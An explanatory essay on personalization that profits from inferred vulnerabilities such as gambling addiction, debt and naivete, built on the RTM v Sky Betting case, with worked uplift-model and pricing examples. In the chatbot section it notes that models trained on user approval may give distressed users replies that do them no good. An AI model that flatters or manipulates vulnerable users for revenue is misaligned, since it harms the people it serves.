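# Personalization that exploits inferred user vulnerabilities for revenue

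## What it means to exploit an inferred vulnerability

Personalization means using data about a person to choose what to show or offer them. An online bookshop personalizes when it recommends titles based on a customer's past orders, and so does a casino that emails a bonus to one customer and nothing to another. In customization, by contrast, users change the settings themselves. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes the two partly by who starts the change.

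Much personalization is welcome. Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, expect that in many cases algorithms will fit products and prices to people better and raise social welfare, but that they will cause harm where consumers lack information. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, pointed out that many people prefer targeted advertisements to random ones and that advertising pays for free email, translation and news, but also warned that firms could use personalized advertisements to exploit people's weaknesses.

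An inferred vulnerability is a weakness, such as addiction, debt or distress, that a system detects from a person's behavior without anyone having told the company about it. The system may detect the weakness without labeling it. Exploiting it means earning more from the person because of it, in a way that leaves them worse off by their own considered judgment. This definition omits motive because people disagree about whether exploitation requires one.

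### One customer, four steps

A British court case shows in unusual detail how a personalization system treated one customer. The customer, whom the courts call RTM, activated an account with the online betting company Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. He was a problem gambler, meaning that his gambling harmed him or others; researchers usually measure problem gambling with a screening questionnaire. He had overcome the problem by early 2019, and he later sued over the company's use of his data. The High Court ruled for him in January 2025. The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in April 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). In September, the UK Supreme Court gave him permission for part of a further appeal, in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The parties mainly dispute what counts as consent. The Court of Appeal did correct the trial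 judge's account of how the system worked, but chiefly about cookies.

Sky Betting held about 500 data points on each customer and updated them continually, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a report on the trial judgment. The company used cookies, small files that track a browser, for its advertising on other websites, but the Court of Appeal found no evidence that it used them for the emails and special offers RTM complained about. It built its customer profiles mainly from transactions, so a betting company's own sales records can be enough for this kind of profiling.

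The company computed scores from the data. A propensity model estimates how likely a customer is to do a particular thing, and Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes several that were disclosed in evidence. One predicted which customers who bet outside matches would also bet during them, and another predicted which bingo players would take up side games. Others flagged "abnormally high activity customers" for a product so that the company could improve its offers to them. The company also worked out each customer's favorite time of day for gambling and whether the customer was "high value", as RTM was.

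It then chose what to send RTM, who received a flood of emails with bonuses, invitations to try new products, and reminders of how much he could have won.

Finally, his responses went back into the system. The marketing team used customers' behavior to measure the effect of its campaigns, and the trial judge called the arrangement "something of a continuous feedback loop". Older accounts tend to stop before this step. Zuiderveen Borgesius, for example, divided behavioral targeting into collection, storage, analysis, disclosure and the targeted advertisement. The feedback step should be treated separately because it lets a company learn which offers work on which people without needing to know why.

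The loop's objective is the quantity that a company builds or trains a system to increase, such as revenue, time spent or approval, and it determines what the loop gets better at. Some marketers score customers by uplift, the change in behavior that an offer causes compared with making no offer. Other scores are used to withhold offers. A harm model predicts which customers are coming to harm or soon will, and a harm check is a rule that withholds offers from customers flagged by a harm model or a set of warning signs. Sky Betting had a harm check, but RTM never triggered it. The trial judge found that the company had set the financial triggers too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Sky Betting said it fundamentally disagreed with the judgment and had changed its controls significantly in the six years before it.

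### Lasting, passing and self-misjudging

The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Great Britain, treats customers as vulnerable when their circumstances make them "especially susceptible to detriment". Under its *Vulnerability statement* (2023), vulnerability can be permanent, temporary or intermittent, and vulnerable people include those who spend more money or time gambling than they want to. This last group nearly fits the idea of being worse off by one's own judgment.

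Vulnerabilities such as addiction, low income and cognitive impairment can persist for years, so they leave a stable pattern in the data. A system that detects this pattern can act on it repeatedly.

Other vulnerabilities, such as grief, a lost job or a losing streak, may last only a night or a season, and the harm comes from targeting people during that time. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) describes an operator that kept offering bonuses to a customer who had told it about a recent bereavement and about struggling with gambling. Automated systems can reach a person much faster. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) recounts how a reporter lost $1,800 in one night by chasing losses and received an invitation related to the US betting company's VIP program the next day. DraftKings denies targeting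 likely losers, according to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026).

People who are healthy, solvent and calm can also be vulnerable if they misjudge their own future behavior. Economists call them naive customers. Suppose a subscription costs $1 for the first month and $40 for the second unless the customer cancels. A customer who is 90% sure of remembering to cancel expects to pay about $5. If the company knows from its records that half of similar customers forget, it expects to receive about $21. The company has not lied about the price, but it can predict what the customer will do better than the customer can, because it has seen thousands of people in the same position.

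The three overlap. A person with an addiction may expect tonight's bet to be their last, and a bad night may bring the addiction back.

### Acting on a weakness without naming it

A system can treat addicted people differently without a record of who is addicted. It needs a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for something the system does not observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a casino's 1,000 customers are problem gamblers. Forty of those 50 often play after one in the morning, and so do 95 of the other 950. If the casino sends a bonus to everyone who often plays that late, it reaches 135 people, of whom 40, or about 30%, are problem gamblers, compared with 5% of all customers. The rule uses only the time of play, and most recipients are not problem gamblers, which is partly why an outsider looking at the rule, or even at the recipients, may see nothing odd.

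In RTM's case, for example, the company's models labeled him "high value" because of behavior that, by the trial judge's account, he had recognized at the time as harmful and out of control. Computer Weekly reported that Sky Betting's own witnesses accepted that, on complete information, some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk. Some profiles record the vulnerability itself. *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022), an investigation for a campaign group, found indicators of personal vulnerability and addictive behavior among the data that gambling operators and their suppliers held. Deleting such indicators would not by itself stop a marketing model from identifying the same people by their deposits and the hours they gamble.

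### Persuasion, price discrimination and strong tastes

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or wants, and the person can ordinarily weigh the message and ignore it. Most advertising is only persuasion. The emails that told RTM what he could have won are close to the line between persuasion and exploitation. A casual bettor might read one and delete it, but for someone already chasing losses, the same true statement appeals to the urge they are trying to resist. Whether the email is exploitation depends on who receives it and what about that person led the company to send it.

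Price discrimination means charging different people different prices for the same thing. The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill argued in 2019 that its merits depend on whether the seller targets preferences or misperceptions, each of which partly determines what a person is willing to pay. Targeting preferences hurts consumers but increases efficiency, because the seller can also serve people whom a single price would have shut out, whereas targeting misperceptions that inflate demand hurts consumers more and may reduce efficiency. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), that the harm is much larger when a buyer pays more because of a greater bias than when the buyer is richer or likes the product better.

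Suppose an item costs $70 to supply. One buyer values it at $90 and pays a personalized price of $90. The seller gains $20, the buyer breaks even, and the sale creates $20 of value. A second buyer would value it at $60 if thinking clearly, but overrates it by $30. This buyer also pays $90 and ends up $30 worse off, while the seller gains the same $20, so the sale destroys $10 of value. An algorithm that estimates only willingness to pay treats the two buyers alike, because both will pay $90.

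A harder case for Bar-Gill's test is an airline that raises a fare because a traveler's searches suggest a funeral. The traveler is not mistaken about what the flight is worth, so the airline is targeting a preference, but grief is still the reason for the higher price. The traveler is better off than with no flight but worse off than if charged the fare other passengers pay. People who disagree about this case mostly disagree about which comparison to use.

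Serving a strong taste is easily confused with exploitation, since in both cases the customer spends heavily and keeps coming back. An angler who buys a ninth fishing rod and is glad of it a year later has a strong taste. RTM is again the borderline case, because the trial judge accepted that he wanted the marketing and "even perhaps craved it". The Court of Appeal observed that the law generally holds people with mental capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions. That rule concerns consent, whereas considered judgment concerns what the person thinks on reflection. RTM's own view of his gambling points toward exploitation. Bets and clicks do not show what a person thinks on reflection. Attempts to stop, complaints and requests for a ban are better evidence, and companies hold some of that too.

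### How five kinds of service earn money

A gambling operator earns what customers stake minus what they win back. Its VIP scheme gives high-value customers personal bonuses, gifts and account managers. The official British definition, in the Gambling Commission's *High Value Customer and VIP Scheme Monitoring*, covers customers whom an operator has identified as commercially valuable enough to warrant enhanced service not available to its other customers. It refers specifically to tailored incentives linked to high spending or frequent play, such as hospitality, a dedicated contact or individual bonuses. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), US lawmakers alleged that the betting company FanDuel had given one customer champagne, Super Bowl tickets and exclusive parties to keep him betting. An online operator can see every bet, deposit and withdrawal to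 the second, and an account manager may also hear about a divorce or a lost job.

A payday loan is a small, high-cost loan due around the borrower's next payday. A typical American charge is $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of about 390%. Lenders earn from fees, and where the law allows renewals, a borrower who cannot repay may pay the fee again to postpone the debt. On a $300 loan, five renewals bring the total fees to $270, and the borrower still owes the $300. The lender can see pay dates and past repayments, and often bank balances, overdrafts and other loans.

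A loot box is a paid item in a video game whose contents are random. Many games that sell them are free to download, so the company depends on the players who buy. Another copy of a virtual sword costs almost nothing to make, so nearly all of each extra purchase is profit. The company sets the odds and can record how long people play, when they lose, what their friends own and which discount got them to start spending again.

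An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will watch, click or react. Users usually pay nothing, and the company sells advertisers space between the posts, so more time in the feed means more space to sell. The system can record what a user lingers over as well as what they choose to like, down to a few seconds' pause on a video about dieting or debt. The user mainly loses time and attention, and that loss is harder to measure than a gambling debt.

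Chatbot companies earn from subscriptions and usage charges, and some also sell advertising. Under a flat subscription, a long conversation costs the company money, so it benefits more from keeping users subscribed than from any single extra message. Many users tell a chatbot outright about their loneliness, illness or debts, so the company has less to infer. The company can also collect ratings of replies and train later models to produce replies that users approve of, but a person in distress may approve of one that does them no good.

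### Where the views part

Disagreements about these businesses are about who pays, whether the systems target those people, and whether exploitation requires intent. As expected, heavy users supply much of the revenue, but people disagree about how many of them are vulnerable and how much of the revenue comes from those who are.

A business can make its money from vulnerable people without singling them out, as when a shop sells lottery tickets to everyone at the same price. To show that a system singles out vulnerable customers, one has to show that they get more offers, or different ones, than they would without the vulnerability.

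Some critics hold that the exploitation is intentional because managers know their offers reach vulnerable people and continue anyway. Others think a system built to raise revenue will reach the same people without anyone choosing to target them. Many companies describe the practice as ordinary marketing to good customers, a few of whom turn out to be unwell. Intent affects the choice of remedy because a ban on deliberate targeting would not stop a system that finds vulnerable people through proxies on its own.

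## Ordinary marketing or knowing exploitation?

Defenders of gambling companies usually begin by arguing that people enjoy gambling. A night at a casino costs money just as a concert does, and people who go often may simply like it more than others do. According to Medical Xpress (2020), researchers who studied the Montreal Casino complained that their field had left the subject of pleasure to the industry, though they criticized casinos too. Research that concentrates on people with gambling problems can't show much about how other gamblers feel.

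The equivalent argument for credit is that some borrowers need it. Suppose someone needs $300 to repair the car they drive to work, and no bank will lend it. A payday loan with a $45 fee would cost them less than losing the job. Economists disagree about how often payday loans work out this well, but a sensible person could take one in these circumstances and be glad they did.

### Treating good customers well

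Heavy spending by a few customers is not suspicious in itself, as Regulus Partners, a gambling industry consultancy, argued in SBC News after The Guardian reported how much of British operators' deposits came from VIPs. Regulus put the average share of the top 3% of customers at about a third and found it in line with income tax receipts, since rich people have far more to spend after covering the basics. Many customers also bet only once or twice a year, on the Grand National horse race or an England football match, so regular players are bound to look like a small minority who supply most of the money.

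The tax comparison shows only that an innocent explanation is possible. A company's biggest depositors may not be its richest customers. The percentages would be identical whether those depositors were surgeons or people borrowing to chase their losses. Regulus accepted that the data could not show whether VIPs could afford what they spent, which it considered the real issue. It also conceded that large parts of the industry had been exploitative in certain instances, sometimes endemically.

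Regulus compared the rate of problem gambling among VIPs who had taken a screening test, 8%, with the rate among online casino players, 8.5%, and concluded that VIP status added no risk. But compared with online sports bettors, whose rate was 3.7%, VIPs look more than twice as likely to be problem gamblers. Also, only a small sample of VIPs had taken the test.

Sarah Ramanauskas, who advises gambling operators on safer gambling, argued in *Being a VIP should be decided by customers* that operators should be able to reward loyalty "as with any other business". She wants customers to choose whether to join a VIP scheme and to be free to leave at any time. But these schemes can cause a discomfort that few people feel about a supermarket loyalty card. Ramanauskas recalled research at the betting company Betfair, where many customers disliked the idea of being VIPs because it drew attention to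 how much they were gambling.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) makes a more general case for treating customers differently, applied to chatbots. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers like directness and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average serves the 40% badly. Learning each user's preferences would serve both groups and let users decide for themselves what a good answer is. Gârbacea admits that personalization could also make psychological manipulation easier, and proposes safety limits that no user's preferences can override.

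Casinos can also use tracking data to help customers. *The Touch-point Collective*, by the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, describes a casino whose data showed young women leaving a popular bank of slot machines at the same time every evening. Men coming out of a nearby show were pestering them. The casino built the women a separate area with the machines they liked, and profits soon passed their earlier level. The women got something they wanted, but the new area would also have made it easier for any who were gambling too much to continue.

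### Protection and displacement

The American Gaming Association, the US casino lobby, holds that addiction lies in people rather than machines, according to Schüll (2013). If so, the sensible response is to find the minority of gamblers with a disorder and help them without making the product worse for everyone else. Operators could find them with the same data that identifies good customers. Ramanauskas wants operators to use their relationships with regular customers to keep each customer's gambling within what they can afford. FanDuel and DraftKings point to tools that help addicted gamblers slow down, according to CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*.

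Protective tools are weak evidence of a company's good faith until someone measures their effects. Ramanauskas noted that customers often don't know about deposit limits and cooling-off periods. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes a TikTok video telling viewers to stop scrolling and go outside, but doesn't settle whether it was good corporate citizenship or something else. A prompt that nearly everyone ignores costs a company almost nothing and looks responsible. The prompt would be stronger evidence if the company had tested several and kept the one that got the most people to leave.

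Defenders also warn that restrictions may send customers to unlicensed sellers, such as loan sharks in the case of payday loans. Regulus thought a ban on VIP schemes might send players who like VIP treatment to illegal gambling operators. Those operators may run no harm checks and may ignore a customer's request to be barred, so a rule that reduces gambling at licensed companies could leave some people worse off.

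The strength of this argument depends on how many customers leave and how much more they then lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that problem gamblers in a VIP scheme lose £10,000 a year each. After a ban, those who stay with the licensed company lose £6,000 and those who move to an illegal site lose £20,000. If 10% move, the average loss falls to £7,400. The ban raises the average loss only if more than about 29% move. Regulus did not estimate how many would move or how much more they would lose. Customers who never wanted to be VIPs, like many at Betfair, seem unlikely to look for an illegal replacement.

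### Machines built for the best customers

Schüll spent nearly two decades interviewing gambling addicts and game designers in the United States. Most of the gamblers she interviewed played to reach what some called "the zone", a trance in which time, money and worries fade. They did not expect to win big. Modern slot machines make the trance easier to reach because a player can finish a game every three or four seconds, with almost no pause between games.

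The industry calls this kind of play "time on device", and it is especially profitable. One slot machine designer told Schüll that "our best customers are not interested in entertainment" and want to be totally absorbed. That is hard to reconcile with the defense that heavy players are buying a fun night out.

Designers built games to suit these players. Many newer machines take money slowly and return a steady flow of small wins. A player might stake $1 across twenty lines and get back 40 cents, and the machine flashes and plays the sounds of a win although the player has lost 60 cents. Schüll cites research by Kevin Harrigan and Mark Dixon, who found that gamblers' brains did not distinguish these false wins from real ones. She also cites the psychiatrist Robert Breen, who found that regular players of video slots became addicted in about a year, compared with three and a half years for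 people who played cards or bet on sports. This difference suggests that the game itself contributes to addiction, unless people prone to rapid addiction also prefer slots.

Casinos also tracked individual players through loyalty cards, which recorded every bet, win and loss and how fast the player pressed the buttons. When Schüll was writing, nearly 70% of American casino patrons used them. The Harrah's chain sorted its customers into 90 segments and marketed to each one differently. At a trade show in 2007, a software company's representative displayed a map of where a casino's older female customers lived and when they played, and asked, "How can we target them better?"

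Schüll has strong evidence of what designers wanted and how addicts play, but weaker evidence of how common the zone is among other players. She cites a Canadian report that most regular players overspend or lose track of time or money, but people also lose track of time when watching a good film. The marketing systems she describes sorted customers by age, habits and profitability, and her account doesn't show that anyone was searching for addiction.

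### Competition without malice

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in their book *Phishing for Phools* that markets will exploit people's weaknesses whatever managers intend. Akerlof explained in an interview with the IMF (2015) that people make mistakes, and that in a market equilibrium someone takes up every opportunity for unusual profit, so if a weakness is profitable, some business will exploit it. Akerlof and Shiller call the result a "phishing equilibrium", where phishing means getting people to do things that are in the seller's interest but not their own.

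Suppose ten casinos earn the same profit, and one starts sending bonuses to people who have just lost heavily. If the bonuses work, that casino can afford more advertising, and the other nine must copy it or shrink. Shiller told ProMarket that competition makes such trickery worse. Akerlof gives the example of credit rating agencies, which were accurate while their clients wanted accuracy but overrated mortgage securities once a low rating meant losing business to a rival.

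Critics doubt that the process is so automatic. A review at Econlib pointed out that the theory treats victims' demand as perfectly inelastic (they keep buying at any price) and the supply of exploiters as perfectly elastic (there is always another one). Some real customers learn to stay away. The Independent Institute objected that economics does not assume selfishness, which leaves room for owners who turn down this kind of profit. That is true, but one unscrupulous rival may put decent owners under pressure unless customers can tell them apart. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply, even finds potential benefits for consumers in a phishing equilibrium.

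The theory also fits awkwardly with the charge of knowing exploitation. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, it holds that companies exploit weaknesses because the market forces them to, not necessarily out of malice. Since the argument depends on exploitation being profitable, a large enough fine or the loss of a license could change companies' incentives.

### Personal and hidden influence

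Shops have priced goods at $9.99 for generations, and good salespeople have always sized up their customers. Ryan Calo (2014) argues in *Digital Market Manipulation* that digital commerce combines the two. A website can reach millions of people, as a billboard does, and adapt to each of them, as a salesperson does.

Calo describes how software could look for moments when customers depart from their usual behavior in ways that make the company money. It could record the circumstances, such as the hour or the place, so that the company can seek them out or recreate them. A company can also learn which kind of pitch works on each person, so that an advertisement calls a toothpaste a best seller for someone who follows the crowd and warns someone else that supplies are limited. Calo acknowledges that he is speculating somewhat about how far companies would go, and that they also have strong reasons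 to "help and delight" their customers.

Calo proposed that regulators step in only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge. His example is a florist who raises the price because the buyer has just had a fight with their spouse. But every buyer would rather pay less, so interests diverge in every sale. Calo answers that manipulation exploits the gap between what people would do if they pursued their own interests and what they do when pushed. To apply that test, a regulator has to know what the customer's interests are, and the two sides dispute this.

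Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, avoid that problem by asking whether the influence is hidden. In their account, persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgment, coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, and manipulation covertly interferes with how someone decides. Friends who show off fine martinis to someone who shouldn't drink are tempting that person but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are trying to do. The same goes for Uber when it lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. If Uber secretly timed its messages to the days when a driver's bills were due, manipulation would be a real worry.

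By this standard, much of a VIP scheme is not manipulative, because a customer who accepts champagne from a casino knows that the casino wants more bets. The timing of an offer may be manipulative, though. If a customer thinks a bonus is a loyalty reward, but the company sent it because people who have just lost heavily are likely to deposit again, the company has hidden something important. Even open temptation can be exploitation as defined here, since a person can see exactly what a casino is doing and still end up worse off in their own view.

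### Does choice reveal preference when self-control fails?

The companies' defense assumes that people value what they choose, an idea economists call revealed preference. An extract from *Phishing for Phools* in Evonomics retells Schüll's account of Mollie, a hotel reservationist in Las Vegas. She drew a map of her life as a circular road joining her workplace, three places where she gambled, her Gamblers Anonymous meeting and the place where she picked up anxiety medicine. When she sat down to play, she knew she would lose.

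Mollie predicts her losses correctly, so she is not a naive customer. A defender could say she is buying relief from anxiety, which the machine supplies. But her choice to go to Gamblers Anonymous also reveals a preference. Anyone who treats her gambling as proof of what she wants has to explain why her attempts to quit don't count.

A gambler's attempts to quit are a better guide to her considered judgment than her continued gambling. Most customers may show no such conflict, and their repeated purchases are decent evidence that they like the product. This defense therefore works for some heavy customers but not others, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell them apart. Susser and colleagues would say that even a weak-willed choice is still the person's own. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the choice made the person better off.

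Ramanauskas's proposal to ask customers whether they want to be VIPs is useful here because it collects their judgment in advance. It would work only if the company asked when customers were calm, not on the morning after a heavy loss.

### Does knowing about harm amount to targeting it?

In the earlier example, a casino's bonus for late-night play reached 135 people, 40 of them problem gamblers. Suppose the manager who wrote the rule doesn't know this until an analyst shows her the figures, and she then keeps the rule because the bonuses are profitable. She now knows that some customers will be harmed, as ladder manufacturers do, but she still isn't choosing people because they are ill, and she would be just as happy with healthy customers who spent as much.

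However, a ladder manufacturer earns nothing from falls. The casino earns more from the 40 because they have a gambling problem, and many would spend less if they recovered. The manager could leave them out once a harm model had flagged them. Her knowledge makes her responsible for continuing, but it does not prove that the system singles out vulnerable people.

The distinction nearly disappears when a company knows that a particular person is vulnerable. The operator kept offering bonuses to a bereaved customer who had mentioned struggling with gambling, so it could not claim to know only about its customers on average.

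Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. Because intent and its effects are hard to prove, they focus on manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. If the casino had hidden why it sent the late-night bonuses, that definition could cover what the manager did after the analyst's visit, even though she never targeted anyone's illness.

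### What evidence would count against each view

The consumer-choice view would be hard to defend if customers who showed signs of distress got more or stronger offers than others who spent the same amount. Internal documents would also count against it if they showed that managers rejected an effective harm check because it cost too much revenue.

The view that companies knowingly exploit unwell people would be weaker if most heavy spenders could afford their spending and were still content with it a year later. It could also be weaker if companies adopted harm checks at real cost, kept them without pressure from regulators, and sent vulnerable customers fewer offers than other customers who spent the same amount.

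A company could test the effect of bonuses by withholding them from a random half of its VIP customers and tracking all their gambling, including on illegal sites. If those customers gambled less in total than the rest and were later glad of it, the bonuses had been producing gambling they didn't want. If they placed the same bets with a rival instead, the bonuses had mostly affected which company got their business.

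## How a revenue objective finds vulnerable people without being told to

Many companies randomly withhold offers from some customers to learn whose spending an offer changes, so that they can stop paying for offers that change nothing. A third view of exploitation starts from this practice. If vulnerable people respond to offers more strongly than others do, a system built to raise revenue will pick them out, even if nobody at the company intends it or knows it is happening.

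Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that many failures of advanced AI systems come from pursuing an easily visible signal and missing the objectives that ought to govern the situation. In their view, greater ability alone would not fix these failures. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't settle when a revenue signal in particular leads to harm. Working that out requires looking at a specific objective and specific customers.

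### Whose spending an offer changes

The uplift of an offer is the revenue a company expects with the offer minus the revenue it expects without it:

uplift(x) = E[revenue | offer, x] − E[revenue | no offer, x]

Here x is what the company has recorded about a customer, and E is the average over customers with the same record. A customer who spends $500 a month with or without a coupon is valuable, but the coupon's uplift for that customer is zero.

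A company can't both send a customer an offer and not send it, so it never observes the uplift for any one person. *We Have It Covered* (2025), a paper on comparing uplift models, describes the usual solution of assigning the offer at random. Among customers with similar records, those who get the offer should then be like those who don't, on average, so the difference in their spending estimates the offer's effect. A machine-learning model can make this comparison for many combinations of features at once. The company then ranks its customers by predicted uplift and sends offers down the list until the next one would cost more than it brings in or the budget runs out.

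Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelCausalNet*, tested a system of this kind on about 4.9 million records of hotel coupon offers from AMap, Alibaba's mapping business. Their model multiplies the predicted chance that a customer will buy by the predicted amount a buyer will spend. They warn that ranking customers by extra purchases can give a quite different order from ranking them by extra revenue. Suppose a coupon raises one customer's chance of booking a $50 room from 10% to 20%, and another's chance of booking a $500 room from 10% to 13%. The first customer adds more expected bookings, but the second adds $15 of expected revenue, compared with $5 for the first. A system judged by revenue therefore favors people whose spending rises most in dollars, even if few of them respond.

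The hotel study doesn't cover vulnerable customers, and a hotel coupon is fairly harmless. But in gambling, the people whose spending rises most may be those who have trouble stopping.

### The $20 bonus

A hypothetical casino has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom gamble compulsively. A $20 bonus causes an ordinary customer to lose an extra $15, so the casino loses $5. The same bonus causes a compulsive customer to lose an extra $120, so the casino gains $100. If everyone gets the bonus, the casino loses $4,750 on the ordinary customers and makes $5,000 on the compulsive ones, for a net gain of $250.

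Now the casino uses an uplift model to choose 100 recipients, and 40 of them turn out to be compulsive gamblers. It makes $4,000 on those 40, loses $300 on the other 60, and nets $3,700. Compulsive gamblers are 40% of the recipients but 5% of all customers, so they are eight times as common among the people chosen.

The model can find vulnerable people through a proxy such as late-night play. If 40 of the 135 late-night players are compulsive gamblers, as in the earlier example, a randomized trial would show the bonus raising losses by an average of about $46 per late-night player and $16 per other player. Since the bonus costs $20, sending it to the late-night players is the obvious business decision, and an analyst could reach it without thinking about addiction.

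The bonus pays for itself in any group where more than one customer in 21 is compulsive. Nearly all the money the casino makes from the bonus comes from a small part of each group, which the averages don't show.

Late-night play is one possible proxy. Someone chasing losses may also deposit several times in a night, raise their stakes after losing, or cancel a withdrawal to keep playing. These habits tend to go together, so each carries much of the same information. Suppose the casino deletes the time of play from its data, and the model instead targets the 140 customers who make several deposits in one night, 40 of whom are compulsive gamblers.

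| Who gets the bonus | Recipients | Compulsive gamblers | Share compulsive | Casino's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | $250 |
| Late-night players | 135 | 40 | 30% | $3,525 |
| Customers with several deposits in a night | 140 | 40 | 29% | $3,500 |
| The uplift model's choices | 100 | 40 | 40% | $3,700 |
| Compulsive gamblers only | 50 | 50 | 100% | $5,000 |

Deleting the time of play costs the casino $25, and the bonus still reaches just as many compulsive gamblers. To remove the signal, the casino would have to delete most of its betting records, including those it uses for harmless marketing. It would also have to delete its records of how each customer responded to earlier bonuses, which are probably the best proxy.

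The example's result depends on its numbers, which real customers may not match. Some compulsive gamblers already bet everything they can get, as the trial judge found RTM had done. A bonus can't make them lose much more, so a model that estimates uplift accurately may select people who could still gamble more instead of those in the worst trouble. But if such a gambler divides the money among several casinos, a bonus may attract more of it to one of them. That casino would measure a large uplift even though the person gambled no more in total.

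Other customers may also respond to bonuses more strongly than compulsive gamblers do. If a bonus would lead 50 rich enthusiasts to happily lose an extra $200 each, a casino with only 50 bonuses would send them all to the enthusiasts. A casino with a larger budget would send bonuses to the compulsive gamblers next.

Finally, harmed customers may leave. Suppose each compulsive gambler would otherwise bring in $900 over the next six months, and the bonus makes one in four go broke or quit at once. The casino gains $100 now but loses an average of $225 later. A system judged by this month's revenue would still send the bonus, but one judged by the year's revenue would learn not to.

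The trial also has to be large enough, because gambling losses vary so much that a few heavy losers could distort the averages in a group of 135 people. A small casino might find no reliable pattern or act on a false one.

### A fee that only naive customers pay

A company can use customer data to set the terms of an offer as well as to choose who receives it. For example, an account might have an advertised price and a late fee. Some customers, whom economists call sophisticated, predict their own behavior correctly and avoid the fee. Naive customers also expect to avoid it but end up paying it. Because both groups expect the same bill, they choose the same account.

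*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) studies what happens when companies learn which customers are likely to be naive. It assumes that collecting a higher fee involves some waste. In its main application, lenders lend more than is socially optimal because larger loans increase the interest that naive borrowers don't expect to pay. The company raises the fee, a, until the extra waste per customer equals the extra income per customer: k′(a) = α. Here k(a) is the waste per customer and α is the share of customers who are naive.

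To see how the rule works, suppose a company spends $100 to serve each customer, 40% of customers are naive, and a fee of $*a* wastes $*a*²/200 per customer. A $40 fee then wastes $8 per customer, and a $100 fee wastes $50.

At first, the companies in this market can't tell the two groups apart. Each extra dollar of fee brings in 40 cents per customer on average, because only the naive customers pay it. A company raises the fee until one more dollar would also add 40 cents of waste, which happens at $40. Serving a customer now costs $108, including the waste, and the fee brings in $16 on average. If competition reduces profit to zero, the advertised price is $92. Sophisticated customers pay only that price, while naive customers also pay the fee, for a total of $132.

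Then the companies learn who is naive. Each extra dollar of fee brings in a full dollar from a customer known to be naive, so the companies raise the fee to $100. Competition cuts the advertised price for these customers to $50, but with the fee they pay $150. Sophisticated customers get an account without the fee and pay $100. Everyone now pays more, but the companies still make no profit because the extra money covers waste, which has risen from an average of $8 per customer to $20.

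Competition doesn't remove the fee, because a customer who expects never to pay it has no reason to switch to a company with a lower fee. Companies compete on the advertised price instead, so before they could tell customers apart, naive customers subsidized sophisticated ones.

Heidhues and Kőszegi contrast naive customers with heavy users who know what they want. If some people often overdraw their bank accounts because they value the convenience, a monopoly bank that can identify them will drop the overdraft fee and charge more for the account, which they will pay because they expect to use it. In the paper's example of naive customers, each overdraws $2 more than expected and gets no benefit from it. They won't pay more for an account in advance, so the bank can profit from the extra overdrafts only through the fee, which it raises for the people it knows to be naive.

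The companies in the model understand their customers' mistakes, but a pricing system without that understanding should arrive at about the same fees by trying different fees on different groups and keeping the most profitable.

Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe markets where knowing which customers are naive does less harm or none. A car dealer who sells useless rustproofing can offer it to everyone and let the naive buyers accept, so identifying them in advance changes nothing. Mobile phone customers may cut their calls short to avoid a charge for extra minutes. If the phone company can identify these customers exactly, it can drop the charge for them, and they stop rationing their calls. Total welfare rises, but that total includes the company's profit, and the naive customers still pay the charge.

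*Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, lists gambling among the markets the model captures. By 2017, Heidhues and Kőszegi still had only limited direct evidence that companies discriminate this way, though they thought it likely.

The outcome can also depend on which other firms have the information. Johnen (2015) studied companies that learn about their own customers and found that consumers would be better off under a policy that disclosed this information to all firms. That policy would conflict with protecting privacy, since it would tell more companies who is easy to exploit.

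### Products that look better than they are

Some people make poor choices because they can't see a product's faults at first. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) calls such products "glossy". A product may be glossy because it looks attractive or because its costs come later, as with some credit cards and subscriptions. A platform can use the purchases, page visits and reviews of similar people to learn which products will look glossy to a particular person, before that person has revealed any weakness.

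A simplified version of the model has two products and lasts two months. A good product is worth $90 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. The user thinks each product is equally likely to be good or bad, and knows that half of bad products are glossy. Bad products without gloss disappoint within the first month, while glossy ones disappoint only after the second.

The user is willing to pay $45 for the first month of either product. If that month passes without disappointment, the user correctly infers from what they can see that the product is twice as likely to be good as to be a glossy bad one, and is willing to pay $60 for the second month.

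But the platform can also see that product A is not glossy and product B is. Only bad products are glossy in this model, so it knows that B is worthless. If it offers B, it collects $45 and then $60, or $105 for certain. If it offers A, which has a two-in-three chance of being good, it collects $85 on average, or $100 if it replaces A with another $45 product whenever A turns out to be bad. So it offers B, and the user pays $105 for nothing. With A alone, the user would have gained $35 on average.

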